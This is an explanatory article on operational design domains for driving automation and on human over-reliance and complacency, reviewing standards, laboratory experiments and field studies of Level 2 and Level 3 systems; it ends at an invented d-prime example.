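# Operational design domains and over-reliance on automated systems

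## What an operational design domain is and what over-reliance means

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which an automated system's makers designed it to work. The term comes from driving. A car may be designed to steer and brake for itself on a motorway, by day and in dry weather. Those conditions are its ODD, and outside them, such as on a country lane in fog, the car may be unable to do either. Aircraft autopilots, medical devices and software agents have comparable limits, but most of the evidence on how people behave around a stated limit comes from cars.

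Such a limit matters because a person usually has to notice when the system reaches it and then take over. Over-reliance makes both less likely. It means depending on automation more than its abilities justify, either by no longer watching it or by using it where its makers never meant it to work.

### How the standards describe the domain

The standard definition of an operational design domain (ODD) is in *J3016* (2021), a set of terms and levels for driving automation from SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers. It includes restrictions on weather, geography and time of day, and any road or traffic characteristics that must be present or absent. One of SAE's examples is a driving feature for slow motorway traffic in fair weather, with good lane markings and no roadworks. Another is a driverless vehicle that operates only inside a military base, in daylight, at no more than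 25 miles per hour.

The first edition of J3016 used the term "driving mode" instead, which SAE later dropped as imprecise. The current edition is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published in April 2021 and still listed as the most recent in mid-2026 in the catalogue of ANSI, the American standards body. A successor is being developed. DIN's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a project entry from the German standards institute, dates the start of that work to August 2023.

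An ODD belongs to a feature, and one car may have several features with different ODDs. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* records a proposal to reflect this in UN drafting by replacing "the ADS" (automated driving system) with "an ADS feature". Each feature has a single ODD, which may contain many conditions, and the feature works as designed only when all of them hold at once. The manufacturer sets the limits of the ODD, generally according to what the technology can do, though SAE notes in a footnote that revenue and risk management may also influence them. A system may therefore work well some way outside its ODD.

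J3016 gives little detail on how to write an ODD down. ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), better known by its number, ISO 34503, sorts the conditions under three headings:

- Scenery is everything with a fixed place, such as the type of road, its lanes and markings, junctions and temporary structures. Traffic lights and opening bridges count as scenery, since their state changes while their position does not.
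- Environmental conditions are temperature, wind, rain, snow, airborne particles and light, and also data connectivity.
- Dynamic elements are the things that move: other road users and the vehicle itself.

The ISO scheme draws on PAS 1883, which the British Standards Institution (BSI) first published as *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020). The current version, BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025), is a guide to applying ISO 34503 and omits the material that the ISO text replaced. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (Hans and Walter, 2025) divides the domain differently, into six layers. It gives temporary changes such as roadworks their own layer because automated systems have particular trouble with them.

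An ODD needs specific limits as well as general categories. If a system can handle only light rain, ISO calls for the ODD to give a figure (below 2.5 mm an hour, in its example), because "rain" without qualification includes cloudbursts. Limits can depend on other conditions. For example, a vehicle might have a top speed of 70 km/h in the dry and 40 km/h in the wet. Limits can also depend on duration, as with an ODD that allows heavy rain for up to two minutes. The system must be able to tell from these limits whether it is still within its ODD.

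The boundary of an ODD is less clear on the road than in its written definition. SAE International describes a motorway feature that needs visible lane lines. When the lines are faded for a short stretch, the feature uses a digital map or follows the car in front, and this does not count as leaving the ODD. When the lines disappear again for longer, the feature prompts the person to take over.

Some edges of an ODD are also much easier for a driver to foresee than others. In *Considering the Human Across Levels of Automation* (2017), Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues sorted the conditions in a Tesla Model S owner's manual into "static" ones, such as tunnels, toll booths and motorway exits, and "dynamic" ones, such as the visibility of lane markings or the presence of a car ahead. A driver who knows the route can anticipate a toll booth, but dynamic conditions can change within seconds. The dynamic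 conditions also differed between features and between two versions of the car's software. A driver may switch on automation to have less to do, but Seppelt and colleagues concluded that getting the full benefit of every feature without using any outside its ODD might require checking conditions almost continuously.

### Who watches the road and who is the fallback

An ODD describes where a system works, but not how the driver and the system divide the driving. SAE describes that division with six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (automation wherever a typically skilled driver could manage). Over-reliance is mainly a problem at Levels 2 and 3. Level 4 is a useful comparison because the system no longer relies on a person. The "fallback" in the table is the person or system that must keep driving, or bring the vehicle to a safe stop, when the automation fails or reaches the edge of its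 ODD.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Fallback | Keeping to the ODD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Driver decides when use is appropriate |
| 3 | System | System | A person, on request | System |
| 4 | System | System | System | System |

At Level 2 the driver supervises throughout, because the feature recognises some events on the road and misses others. *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE* (2026), a guide to the levels from the Russian newspaper Kommersant, lists BMW, Ford and Tesla among the makers of Level 2 systems. It also labels Level 2 "hands off" and Level 3 "eyes off". These labels are popular, but they are not SAE's, and "hands off" is misleading because the Tesla software that Seppelt and colleagues examined required hands on the wheel.

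At Level 3 the person may look away but must stay receptive to a takeover request, the signal to resume control. SAE compares this to noticing a ringing telephone without having monitored it. According to ISO's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, which is technically equivalent to SAE's J3016, the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request, and the person is then expected to act. Honda was the first manufacturer to sell a car with a Level 3 feature, in 2021.

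At Level 4 the person is a passenger. If the ODD ends and nobody takes the wheel, the vehicle carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre, which usually means slowing to a stop in the safest place it can reach. Waymo's robotaxis operate at this level. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) lists a clarification of the line between Levels 3 and 4 first among the changes in the last revision, which suggests the distinction had been unclear.

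An automated vehicle that needs no human fallback may still get help from people. Hans and Walter point out that robotaxi companies keep remote assistants, who advise a vehicle when it has stopped and cannot find a way to proceed. SAE treats such advice as compatible with Level 4, but if a remote person must perform the fallback, the feature is Level 3. Hans works for a company that sells remote driving, a rival to remote assistance, so the paper's preference between the two deserves some caution.

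The last column of the table may matter most for over-reliance. SAE expects features at Levels 3 and 4 to monitor and enforce their own ODD and to refuse to engage outside it. It does not expect this at Level 2, where the ODD's limits can be defined by as little as a paragraph in the owner's manual.

The levels also reflect design intent. The manufacturer assigns a level to its feature based on the design, and SAE holds that no set of tests could establish the level from outside. The design also determines the human's role, so a driver who stops watching the road under Level 2 automation is still supposed to watch it.

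### Three meanings of "limit"

A system's limits can mean three different things. A *condition limit* restricts where and when the system may operate. A *performance limit* is something the system can fail to do even when all those conditions are met. A *division of responsibility* is the point where the machine's job stops and the person's begins. These labels are for convenience. The standards do not use them, but they contain the material for all three.

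An operational design domain (ODD) defines the conditions in which a feature is designed to operate. J3016 addresses performance limits separately, noting that Level 2 features can detect and respond to only some events. Its ISO counterpart adds that a temporary lapse caused by an inherent design limitation is not a "system failure" at Level 2, so a feature that misses an obstacle may be working as designed. The automation levels describe how responsibility is divided between the human and the system. ISO states that the human's role is not part of the ODD, and SAE International calls roles and conditions "orthogonal", meaning that either can vary without the other. However, SAE combines the two in one scale for simplicity, which may be one reason people confuse them.

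An invented example helps here. Take a feature that steers and controls speed on motorways, the kind of product that ISO's *Intelligent transport systems — Motorway chauffeur systems (MCS)* (2026) deals with. A short ODD for it might read:

For example, an operational design domain might limit the scenery to motorways with a central barrier and clear lane markings, and exclude roadworks and toll plazas. The environment might be limited to daylight, in dry weather or rain below 2.5 mm an hour, with no snow or fog. The dynamic elements might be limited to motor traffic and a speed of up to 90 km/h for the vehicle itself.

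Now it starts to rain at 10 mm an hour. The car has reached a limit on its operating conditions, and the text of the ODD determines whether the feature may still be used. A Level 3 system has to compare the weather with its ODD and request a takeover, preferably before the worst of the rain arrives. With a Level 2 system, the driver may have to notice the rain, remember the rule and switch the feature off.

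In the next example, the afternoon is dry, every condition in the ODD is met, and a car is stopped in the lane ahead. The feature follows moving traffic well but often fails to brake for a stationary vehicle at 90 km/h. This is a performance limit that the ODD does not describe. At Level 2, the driver must see the car and brake, and crash investigators have encountered this situation on real roads. At Level 3, the system must detect the car, and a feature that regularly missed it would not meet the requirements of its level.

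Some performance limits cannot be turned into ODD conditions. "No stationary vehicles in the lane", for example, would fit under the heading of dynamic elements, but ISO requires conditions that the system can check. The system could recognize that it had left its domain only by detecting a stationary vehicle, which it tends to miss. The driver therefore has to know about such limits separately, or else watch the road as if anything might go wrong.

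In the last case, the weather is fine, the road is clear and the driver is asleep. The division of responsibility has broken down, although the car has reached neither a condition limit nor a performance limit. How badly it has broken down depends only on the automation level. A Level 2 driver fails at the task as soon as their eyes close. A sleeping Level 3 user is still the fallback in SAE's terms, although "improperly" asleep, and nothing visibly goes wrong until they fail to respond to a takeover request. Some vehicles would then stop in their lane as a last resort. At Level 4, the sleeper is a passenger and has done nothing wrong.

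### Over-reliance and the terms around it

Researchers were debating over-reliance long before cars had ODDs. In *Humans and Automation: Use, Misuse, Disuse, Abuse* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley called it "misuse", meaning that people rely on automation too heavily and then monitor it badly or make biased decisions. "Use" was their neutral term for an operator's choice to switch automation on or off. "Disuse" meant neglecting automation that would have helped, often after too many false alarms. "Abuse" meant designers and managers automating a task without regard for the people who must work with the result. A measure that makes drivers warier of automation may therefore move them from misuse to disuse.

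Drivers can over-rely on a system in two ways, by ceasing to watch while it is inside its ODD or by using it outside the ODD. Seppelt and colleagues found early evidence of the second in a questionnaire in autumn 2016. Of 13 Tesla owners around Boston who used Autopilot, the company's Level 2 package, on ordinary roads, seven reported using it in rain or snow, which the manual listed as conditions that impair its performance. Six of the 13 had used the manual to learn about the system. The sample is tiny, all but one of the owners were men, and Tesla has revised the software many times since. The survey also could not distinguish drivers who did not know the limit from drivers who knew it and carried on, and the two groups would need different remedies. The manual's wording may not have helped, since a warning that rain impairs performance is weaker than a rule against using Autopilot in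 rain.

*Automation complacency* is narrower than over-reliance and concerns attention. According to Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, definitions generally agree on three elements: a person is monitoring an automated system, monitors it less often than the task requires, and performs worse as a result. The third element is contentious because it defines complacency partly by the poor performance that complacency is supposed to cause. Some researchers therefore prefer to compare a person's rate of checking with an optimal rate. They must then specify the optimal rate, which may be quite low for a system that almost never fails.

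Complacency also differs from trust. A busy operator may neglect a system he does not much trust because he has other work to do. Merritt and colleagues tested the distinction in an online survey of 475 people. Respondents' attitudes towards monitoring predicted how often they said they would check the automation in imagined scenarios, even after accounting for their general trust in machines. Those who valued monitoring were less complacent, with a correlation of −0.42. The survey did not measure where respondents actually looked.

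The standard account of trust is Lee and See's *Trust in Automation: Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2004). They treat trust as an attitude, the belief that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They distinguish *calibration*, which is how well trust matches what the system can do, from *resolution*, which is how finely trust varies with differences in the system's capability. A stated ODD is mainly relevant to resolution. A driver whose trust is about right on average but doesn't change with the weather will trust the car too little in sunshine and too much in a cloudburst.

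*Mode confusion* is a different mistake, in which the operator believes the system is in one mode when it is in another. A driver may think the car is steering itself when only the cruise control is on. That driver can leave the lane even with perfectly calibrated trust in the steering system, because the system is off.

SAE J3016 lists "over-reliance due to complacency" among the reasons for a system to monitor its user. It describes such monitoring as most useful at Levels 2 and 3, because field evidence had shown no significant misuse at Level 1, and vehicles at Level 4 and above can bring themselves to a safe stop.

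It is much less obvious that a clearly stated ODD reduces over-reliance. Drivers who know the limits might look up when the rain gets heavier or their exit approaches, but they might also conclude that they need not watch the road inside those limits. That conclusion is correct at Level 3, where the feature is meant to let drivers look away, but it is a mistake at Level 2, where it can lead them to miss a stationary car.

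Levels 2 and 3 are also becoming harder for drivers to tell apart. Vezess' *Érdekes döntést hozott az ENSZ, a magyar autósokat is érintheti* (2026), a report on a Hungarian motoring site, describes UN rules from January 2026 that allow assistance systems to start lane changes and overtaking without the driver's separate approval and, on motorways, with the driver's hands off the wheel. The industry calls this "Level 2++", although SAE does not allow intermediate levels. Legally it remains Level 2, and the driver is responsible for whatever the car does. Such a system and a Level 3 one may both work on motorways, so a driver who knows only the ODD cannot tell whether to keep watching the road.

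## Why attention falls while automation works within its limits

The driver of a car with Level 2 automation is supposed to watch the road even when every condition in the ODD holds and the car is driving well. Supervision is hardest then, because there are almost no errors to catch.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the same problem in industrial plants, decades before it reached cars. She argued that automation may expand the problems with a human operator instead of eliminating them. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator responsible for abnormal conditions, which tend to be the hardest part of the work. The rest of the time, the operator monitors a process that nearly always runs well. Bainbridge cited vigilance research in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very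 little was happening. An alarm could replace this monitoring, but someone would still have to notice if the alarm stopped working.

Monitoring looks no easier after forty more years of research. Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026) conclude in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously* that vigilance deteriorates quickly and reliably, and that motivation often fails to prevent it. They criticise ergonomists for still giving people monitoring jobs.

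Attention can decline gradually. A driver who has just started to use a Level 2 motorway feature might check the lane and the traffic every few seconds, and each time the car is where it should be. After a few weeks the driver expects this. Then something distracts the driver, perhaps a phone message or a child in the back seat, and the driver looks away because the driving seems to be under control. Nothing bad happens, so the next look away lasts a little longer. When the feature eventually fails to detect a stationary car, the driver sees it late and has less time to brake.

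### The reliability experiment

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reproduced this decline in the laboratory in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993). They described their results as the first empirical evidence of complacency's effect on performance. Forty people took part in two experiments on a PC-based flight simulation. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues had already described what appears to be the first experiment, with 24 adults aged 19 to 43, in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992), a report for the US Navy.

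The participants had three tasks at once. Two were manual: they kept a moving target centred with a joystick and pumped fuel between tanks to hold two of them at a set level. The third was to watch four gauges for a pointer that had drifted out of its normal range, a malfunction that the automation usually caught. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. When the automation caught one, a red light came on and the computer fixed the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

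The experimenters varied the automation's reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions it caught. In the constant-reliability group, it caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block (87.5%) for half the participants and 9 (56.25%) for the other half. For the variable-reliability group, it switched between those two rates every ten minutes. Everyone completed four 30-minute sessions, and the experimenters shut the automation off for the last 20 minutes.

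The groups started out about equal, but from the second block onwards, people with variable automation caught significantly more of the malfunctions that the automation missed. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's rate stayed low. When the automation shut down, the constant group improved but never caught up. Both groups had done well when they watched the gauges by hand in practice. They did not differ in reaction time, tracking or fuel management, so the variable group monitored better without doing worse on other tasks.

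Within the constant group, it made no significant difference whether the automation missed two malfunctions per block or seven, which doesn't fit the idea that people stop checking because failures are rare. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted that consistency would matter, drawing on the psychologist Ellen Langer. She proposed that people form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it, and that the view hardens each time the device behaves the same way. But the comparison of the two constant rates involved few people, and other work suggests that reliability does matter. Merritt and colleagues cite an experiment in which people caught more failures when automation was less reliable, although still fewer than when they did the whole job by hand.

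The experimenters told participants that the automation was imperfect and that they had to catch what it missed, but also told them to focus on the tracking and fuel tasks. Some of the neglect of the gauges may therefore have come from following instructions. The neglect also depended on having other tasks to do. In the second experiment of the 1993 paper, the gauges were the only task, and Parasuraman and colleagues found that detection was very efficient at every level of reliability.

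An employer looking at results would find this kind of poor monitoring hard to notice while the automation works. If the automation catches a share *r* of the malfunctions and the person catches a share *p* of the rest, together they catch *r* + (1 − *r*)*p*. With *r* at 87.5%, a perfect monitor brings the total to 100%, and someone who catches only a third of the rest brings it to about 92%. If the automation then fails completely, *r* drops to zero, and the totals become 100% for the perfect monitor and 33% for the other.

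An operational design domain (ODD) is partly meant to keep a system where it behaves consistently. The better the manufacturer defines the ODD, the more conditions inside it resemble the experiment's constant-reliability condition, in which monitoring was worst. The comparison is loose, since the laboratory automation failed at least twice every ten minutes and a saleable car fails far less often. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency could do damage even at reliabilities between 99% and 100%, but they did not test any that high. The results do suggest that a system's good behaviour inside its ODD cannot be relied on to make drivers supervise it well.

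### The arithmetic of looking up

Longer gaps between glances at the road can leave a driver too little time to respond to a hazard. Suppose a hazard is visible for 5 seconds before the car reaches it, and the driver needs 2 seconds to respond. The driver must then notice it within the first 3 seconds. If the driver looks up briefly every *T* seconds, and the hazard is equally likely to appear at any point between two glances, the chance of responding in time is 3/*T* when *T* is more than 3, and 100% otherwise.

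Real glances are less regular. If they come at random with the same average gap, the chance is lower, at 1 − e^(−3/*T*), because some gaps are much longer than average.

| Average gap between glances | Chance with regular glances | Chance with random glances |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 100% | 63% |
| 6 seconds | 50% | 39% |
| 12 seconds | 25% | 22% |
| 30 seconds | 10% | 10% |

Suppose that once every 1,000 hours, on average, the feature meets a hazard it cannot handle. Someone who uses it for 250 hours a year, roughly an hour each working day, will meet one of these failures every four years on average and has a 78% chance of meeting none in a given year. If this driver looks up every 12 seconds, three quarters of the failures will end in a late response. That is still only about one late response every five years, so experience gives the driver almost no reason to look up more often.

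Across a fleet, a hundred thousand such drivers would together meet 25,000 failures a year and respond too late to nearly 19,000 of them. These numbers are invented, and a late response may not cause a crash, but for any rare failure the manufacturer can see a pattern that no single driver can.

### Whether checking less is a mistake

The same numbers can also be used to defend the driver. Over 1,000 hours, looking up every 12 seconds takes 300,000 glances, and looking up every 3 seconds takes 1.2 million. The extra 900,000 glances raise the chance of catching a single failure from 25% to 100%. For someone minding a machine that occasionally jams, that many extra glances would be a waste of attention.

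Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for failing to detect signals. Aerossurance, an aviation consultancy, quotes this objection in its article *Complacency*, which questions whether the word helps accident investigators. A person with several things to watch cannot look at all of them at once, so even someone who divides attention in the best possible way will sometimes miss something. A missed signal therefore does not prove complacency, which is one reason to compare people's rate of checking with an optimal rate instead.

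*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* offers some evidence that people make good use of the attention they withdraw from automation. In a separate experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues gave 24 people the same three tasks and automated one of them for ten minutes at a time. People did better at tracking and at monitoring the gauges when another task was automated, though the benefit shrank with practice. Their supervision of the automated task was patchy, and they later reported noticing half of the small deviations planted in automated tracking, 40% of those in automated gauge-watching and 25% of those in automated fuel management. These figures depend on memory because the experimenters deliberately didn't ask after every block.

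*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tests the objection more directly. The model calculates the most efficient way to divide attention in a flight simulation. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, which is evidence against the idea that reliability alone justifies fewer checks. Applied to existing data, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have. However, they became more efficient over time. Complacency should have made them less efficient, so the result counts against it as the explanation for their poor monitoring overall.

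Moray and Inagaki are right that a single miss is weak evidence about the person who missed, but this defence is less convincing on the road. It holds only if the person knows roughly how often the system fails and how much harm a failure does, and the driver in the example cannot learn the failure rate from experience. Some of the harm also falls on people outside the car, who have not agreed to the driver's strategy. And a rate of checking that is sensible for the driver may still be far too low for a Level 2 design to be safe, in which case the design is at least partly at fault.

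### Where the attention goes

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), an influential review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, shifted the discussion of complacency from attitudes to attention. They argue that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with an automated one and people favour the manual tasks. Merritt and colleagues note that Parasuraman and Manzey accept this strategy may be rational, particularly when the automation is highly reliable. It still delays the discovery of errors. Neglect also tends to reinforce itself, because an uneventful stretch gives no sign that anything was at risk. Training people to be experts does not fully solve the problem, since researchers have found complacency in both experts and novices.

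Eye-tracking studies support this account. Merritt and colleagues describe research in which operators who missed automation errors had looked less at the part of the screen that displayed the automated process. Two other teams put the automated task in the centre of the screen, but this did not solve the problem.

In *Attention and automation*, Young and Stanton propose a rival explanation, that a person's capacity for attention shrinks when the workload is low. If they are right, a driver with nothing to do has less attention available, as well as less reason to use it. Taking away the driver's phone makes sense if attention has moved to a competing task, but it might leave an idle driver no better off if capacity has shrunk.

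The 1993 experiments favour the explanation that other tasks compete for attention, since people monitored the gauges well when that was their only task. But they had a malfunction to find every ten minutes, while a motorway driver can go for hours without one. Bainbridge's half-hour limit applies to this kind of monitoring, where little happens. Competing tasks and long uneventful stretches could easily both reduce attention on the same drive.

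Neither explanation requires the operator to be lazy or smug. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a computer simulation, built from simple connected units, that reproduces the basic complacency effect and the effects of variable reliability, greater task complexity, and occasionally handing control back to the operator. This does not prove that people work in the same way, but it shows that a fairly simple mechanism can produce the pattern without anything resembling an attitude.

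### Whether more automation makes it worse

If attention drifts from whatever a machine is handling, giving the machine more of the job should cause more trouble. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey, 2014) examined this in a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. It ranked systems by degree of automation, which rises as a machine goes from gathering and analysing information to choosing actions and carrying them out. A higher degree of automation improved routine performance and, less clearly, reduced workload, but it also left people less aware of the situation and less able to perform well when the automation failed. This harm was most likely once automation went from analysing information to selecting actions, and a Level 2 car both selects actions and carries them out.

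Most of that evidence comes from laboratories. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning looked for the same trade-off among trained operators in a realistic simulation of a nuclear plant's control room and reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* that they did not find it. Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues replied in 2020 that the experiment was not a proper test, partly because it did not measure routine performance and may have had too few participants to detect an effect.

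The dispute leaves the trade-off uncertain for professional crews, who have training, procedures and colleagues to fall back on. It offers less reassurance about drivers, because someone alone in a car, with ten minutes' instruction from a salesman and a phone within reach, is more like the laboratory volunteer than the reactor operator.

### Evidence from cars

Some of the clearest field evidence comes from a trial by MIT and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. Reagan and colleagues reported it in *Disengagement from Driving When Using Automation During a 4-Week Field Trial* (2021). Twenty drivers in Massachusetts each borrowed a car for four weeks and drove it on ordinary roads. Ten had a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system, and ten had a Range Rover Evoque with adaptive cruise control, which controls speed but does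 not steer. By the end of the trial, drivers using Pilot Assist were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as handling a phone or taking both hands off the wheel.

The trial is valuable because the change over time matches the gradual decline expected from the laboratory work. But the sample was small, and drivers chose when to switch the system on. They may have chosen easy stretches of road, where looking away carried less risk.

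Drivers took their hands off the wheel much sooner in a British study. *Is partially automated driving, a bad idea?* (Banks, Eriksson and colleagues, 2018) analysed video of 12 people who each drove a Tesla Model S for about 40 minutes on public roads in Warwickshire. The car ran version 7 of Autopilot, which is now long out of date. All 12 had used driver assistance before, and the researchers reminded them that they were responsible for the car in every mode. A safety driver sat beside them.

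That version of Autopilot displayed a message to hold the wheel after 60 seconds without hands on it, and added a sound 15 seconds later. Eleven of the 12 drivers triggered the message, 20 times in all, and seven of those warnings escalated to the sound. Banks and colleagues reported a total of 21.75 minutes of hands-free driving in about eight hours. This understates how much of the automated driving was hands-free. The total is exactly 20 minutes plus seven periods of 15 seconds, so it leaves out every hands-free spell shorter than a minute, and the eight hours include manual driving.

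Hand position is an imperfect measure of attention, and the study had no eye tracking. In one 77-second spell, the driver seemed to be watching the world outside the car and to have missed the message on the display. But another spell involved a driver drinking coffee for about 11 seconds with no hands on the wheel and, judging by posture, no attention on the road. The same driver also turned round for a few seconds to talk to the experimenter. Two drivers deliberately tested the limits of the ODD, one of them by signalling to leave the carriageway to see whether the car would do it.

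Banks and colleagues conclude that Level 2 requires drivers to do something people cannot do. They propose that drivers keep control of either steering or speed, or else hand over entirely at Level 4. Twelve short drives are too little evidence for such a broad conclusion, particularly as the experiment prompted people to give up and resume control at set points. The argument rests mainly on the older vigilance research. The drives suggest that the problem can appear within an hour of first using the system, even with an observer in the next seat.

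Trust in the automation seems to be one reason drivers look away from the road. In *Effects of automation trust in drivers’ visual distraction during automation*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2021) put 48 drivers in a simulator for half an hour of automated motorway driving while a video played on a tablet at the steering wheel. The drivers had to brake whenever a picture of a pedestrian appeared. Those who scored above average on a trust questionnaire watched the video more and responded to the pedestrians less accurately and more slowly. These differences mostly appeared early in the drive, and in the last ten minutes the two groups were about equally accurate. Variety shows also drew more attention than news. Zhang and colleagues measured trust but did not manipulate it, so some other trait could explain both the trust and the watching.

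Even a driver who looks up may not act. Britten, Johns and colleagues (2023), in *Do you trust me?*, studied this on a test track in Virginia, using a car that seemed to drive itself at Level 3 while a human drove it from the back seat. After about two hours on public roads, the participants were travelling at 45 miles per hour when they came upon a cardboard box in their lane, and the car braked or swerved to avoid it. Of the 34 people with usable video, only two took over, and about a third reached for the steering wheel. Not taking over was the right choice here, because the car avoided the box, and the participants knew that the experimenter behind them had a second set of controls.

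At Level 2 the same restraint can be dangerous. Britten and colleagues cite earlier studies in which some drivers hit an object in the road with their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. The 3/*T* estimate is too optimistic for such drivers because it assumes that everyone who sees a hazard in time will respond to it.

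## Whether knowing a system's limits reduces over-reliance

When drivers expect too much of a car, the usual remedy is to tell them more about it. Manufacturers list unsuitable conditions in the owner's manual, dealers explain the controls, and the word "Assist" in a product name suggests that the driver still has to drive. The assumption is that people who know what a system cannot do will rely on it only where they should.

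Information about a system's limits can reduce over-reliance only if the driver comes across it, understands it and remembers it months later. The driver must then recognise that it applies to the road ahead and act in time. Any of these steps can fail, and most studies test only one or two of them.

### What drivers know

Many drivers do not know the limits of the systems they use. *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), a UK Department for Transport review of 59 studies of Level 2 systems, concludes that drivers often overestimate how well these systems cope with bad weather and complicated traffic. Thirty of the studies involved real driving.

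Zhang and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one that ran the tablet-video experiment, conducted one of the surveys in the review. They asked more than 700 Tesla owners and non-owners in China about Autopilot. Only 9% knew that it could not accurately detect pedestrians at night, and around 20% wrongly believed they could take their hands off the wheel while it was active. Owners knew no more than non-owners, although every question came from an owner's manual. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the manuals were too long and that dealers gave buyers too little guidance.

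The same people did better on questions about their own role, averaging 3.87 on a five-point scale for knowing that they had to monitor Autopilot. Drivers can evidently know that they have to monitor the car without knowing what it is likely to miss.

People are also unreliable judges of their own knowledge, and drivers who already feel well informed have little reason to read the manual. The Department for Transport cites two studies in which drivers rated their understanding highly and then did badly on a test, particularly on questions about limitations. A Chinese study found that ratings matched scores more closely.

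Most of these studies asked about limits in the abstract, but Bhusari (2018), in *A Methodology for the assessment of Operational Design Domain*, asked people to judge the ODD while driving. The participants had all used lane-keeping systems before, and they drove a Tesla Model S on public roads in the Netherlands. Bhusari used the owner's manual to sort four situations on the route by whether Tesla intended its steering feature to work there.

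Among drivers, 68.7% misjudged a city road with no edge markings, which was outside the ODD, and 81.2% misjudged a spot near a motorway exit, where the manual left it unclear whether the feature would work. These percentages match 11 and 13 drivers out of 16, so the sample was very small. Most of those who were wrong thought the car was inside its ODD. Drivers made few mistakes in a tunnel and on a motorway curve, both inside the ODD, but someone who assumed the feature worked everywhere would also have got those right.

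The car's design may have encouraged the mistake on the city road, because the driver could still switch on the steering feature there. The motorway exit is a different problem, because drivers cannot learn where an operational design domain ends if the manufacturer hasn't clearly said.

### Product names and the self-driving impression

Some drivers form their expectations from the name alone. IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* reports that researchers gave more than 2,000 drivers the names of five Level 2 systems, without the car brands or any other information: Autopilot, Traffic Jam Assist, Super Cruise, Driving Assistant Plus and ProPILOT Assist. "Autopilot" was the name most likely to make them think that drivers could look away and think about other things.

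Regular use does not reliably correct the first impressions measured in that survey. *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2024) surveyed 604 people who regularly used Super Cruise, Autopilot or ProPILOT Assist. In all three groups, people said they were more likely to do other things while using the system than while driving unassisted. Many also said they were comfortable treating their system as self-driving, although none of the three was.

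The table combines those shares with details of the cars and owners from IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022), an earlier account of the same survey. The table describes the products as they were then.

| | Super Cruise | Autopilot | ProPILOT Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable treating it as self-driving | 53% | 42% | 12% |
| Hands-free driving allowed | Yes | No | No |
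| Camera watching the driver | Yes | Yes, from 2021 | No |
| Lockout after ignored warnings | Yes | Yes | No |
| Owners | Mostly men, mostly over 50 | Mostly men, a quarter under 35 | Men and women about equally, wide range of ages |

General Motors restricts Super Cruise to roads it has mapped, the tightest location limit of the three systems. Yet its users were the most comfortable treating it as self-driving, possibly because they take the restriction as a guarantee that the system can handle any road where it is available.

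The survey cannot show that the map had this effect, because the systems differ in too many other ways. Hands-free driving is at least as plausible an explanation. In a French simulator study described by the Department for Transport, Cahour and colleagues (2021) found that people took hands-off driving to mean the system would manage by itself, while keeping their hands on the wheel made them feel responsible. IIHS also points to television advertisements in which Super Cruise drivers clapped along to a song. People who already want a self-driving car may also be more likely to buy one that allows hands-free driving.

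"Autopilot" was the most misleading name, but a larger share of Super Cruise users than Autopilot users treated their system as self-driving. A less misleading name might correct a buyer's first impression, and there may be separate legal reasons to require one in marketing, but the name is only one of many things that shape what an owner believes.

### Whether people who know more rely less

Telling people about a system's limits is meant to make their trust in it more appropriate, but most studies have asked whether people who know more trust the system less. The Department for Transport found mixed results. In their Chinese survey, Zhang and colleagues found that people who understood Autopilot better trusted it less and relied on it less. But DeGuzman and Donmez (2024) surveyed 369 Canadian drivers who used Level 2 systems and found no link between trust and scores on a knowledge test.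 Drivers who *believed* they understood the systems trusted them more.

Information about a system's limits could be perfectly effective and still show no link with average trust. Learning what a car can do should lower trust among people who trust it too much and raise it among people who trust it too little, so in a mixed group the two changes could cancel out. It is more useful to ask whether people get better at telling situations where they can rely on the system from those where they can't.

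Psychologists measure this with a statistic called *d′* ("d-prime"). Suppose that drivers watch a set of road scenes and decide in each whether they would take over. *H* is the share of scenes needing a takeover in which they say yes, and *F* is the share of the other scenes in which they also say yes. Then

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *z* converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve. A higher *d′* means that the driver separates the two kinds of scene better. These invented figures show why it matters:

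| | Takes over when needed | Takes over when not needed | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 20% | 0.84 |
| After learning to tell scenes apart | 80% | 20% | 1.68 |
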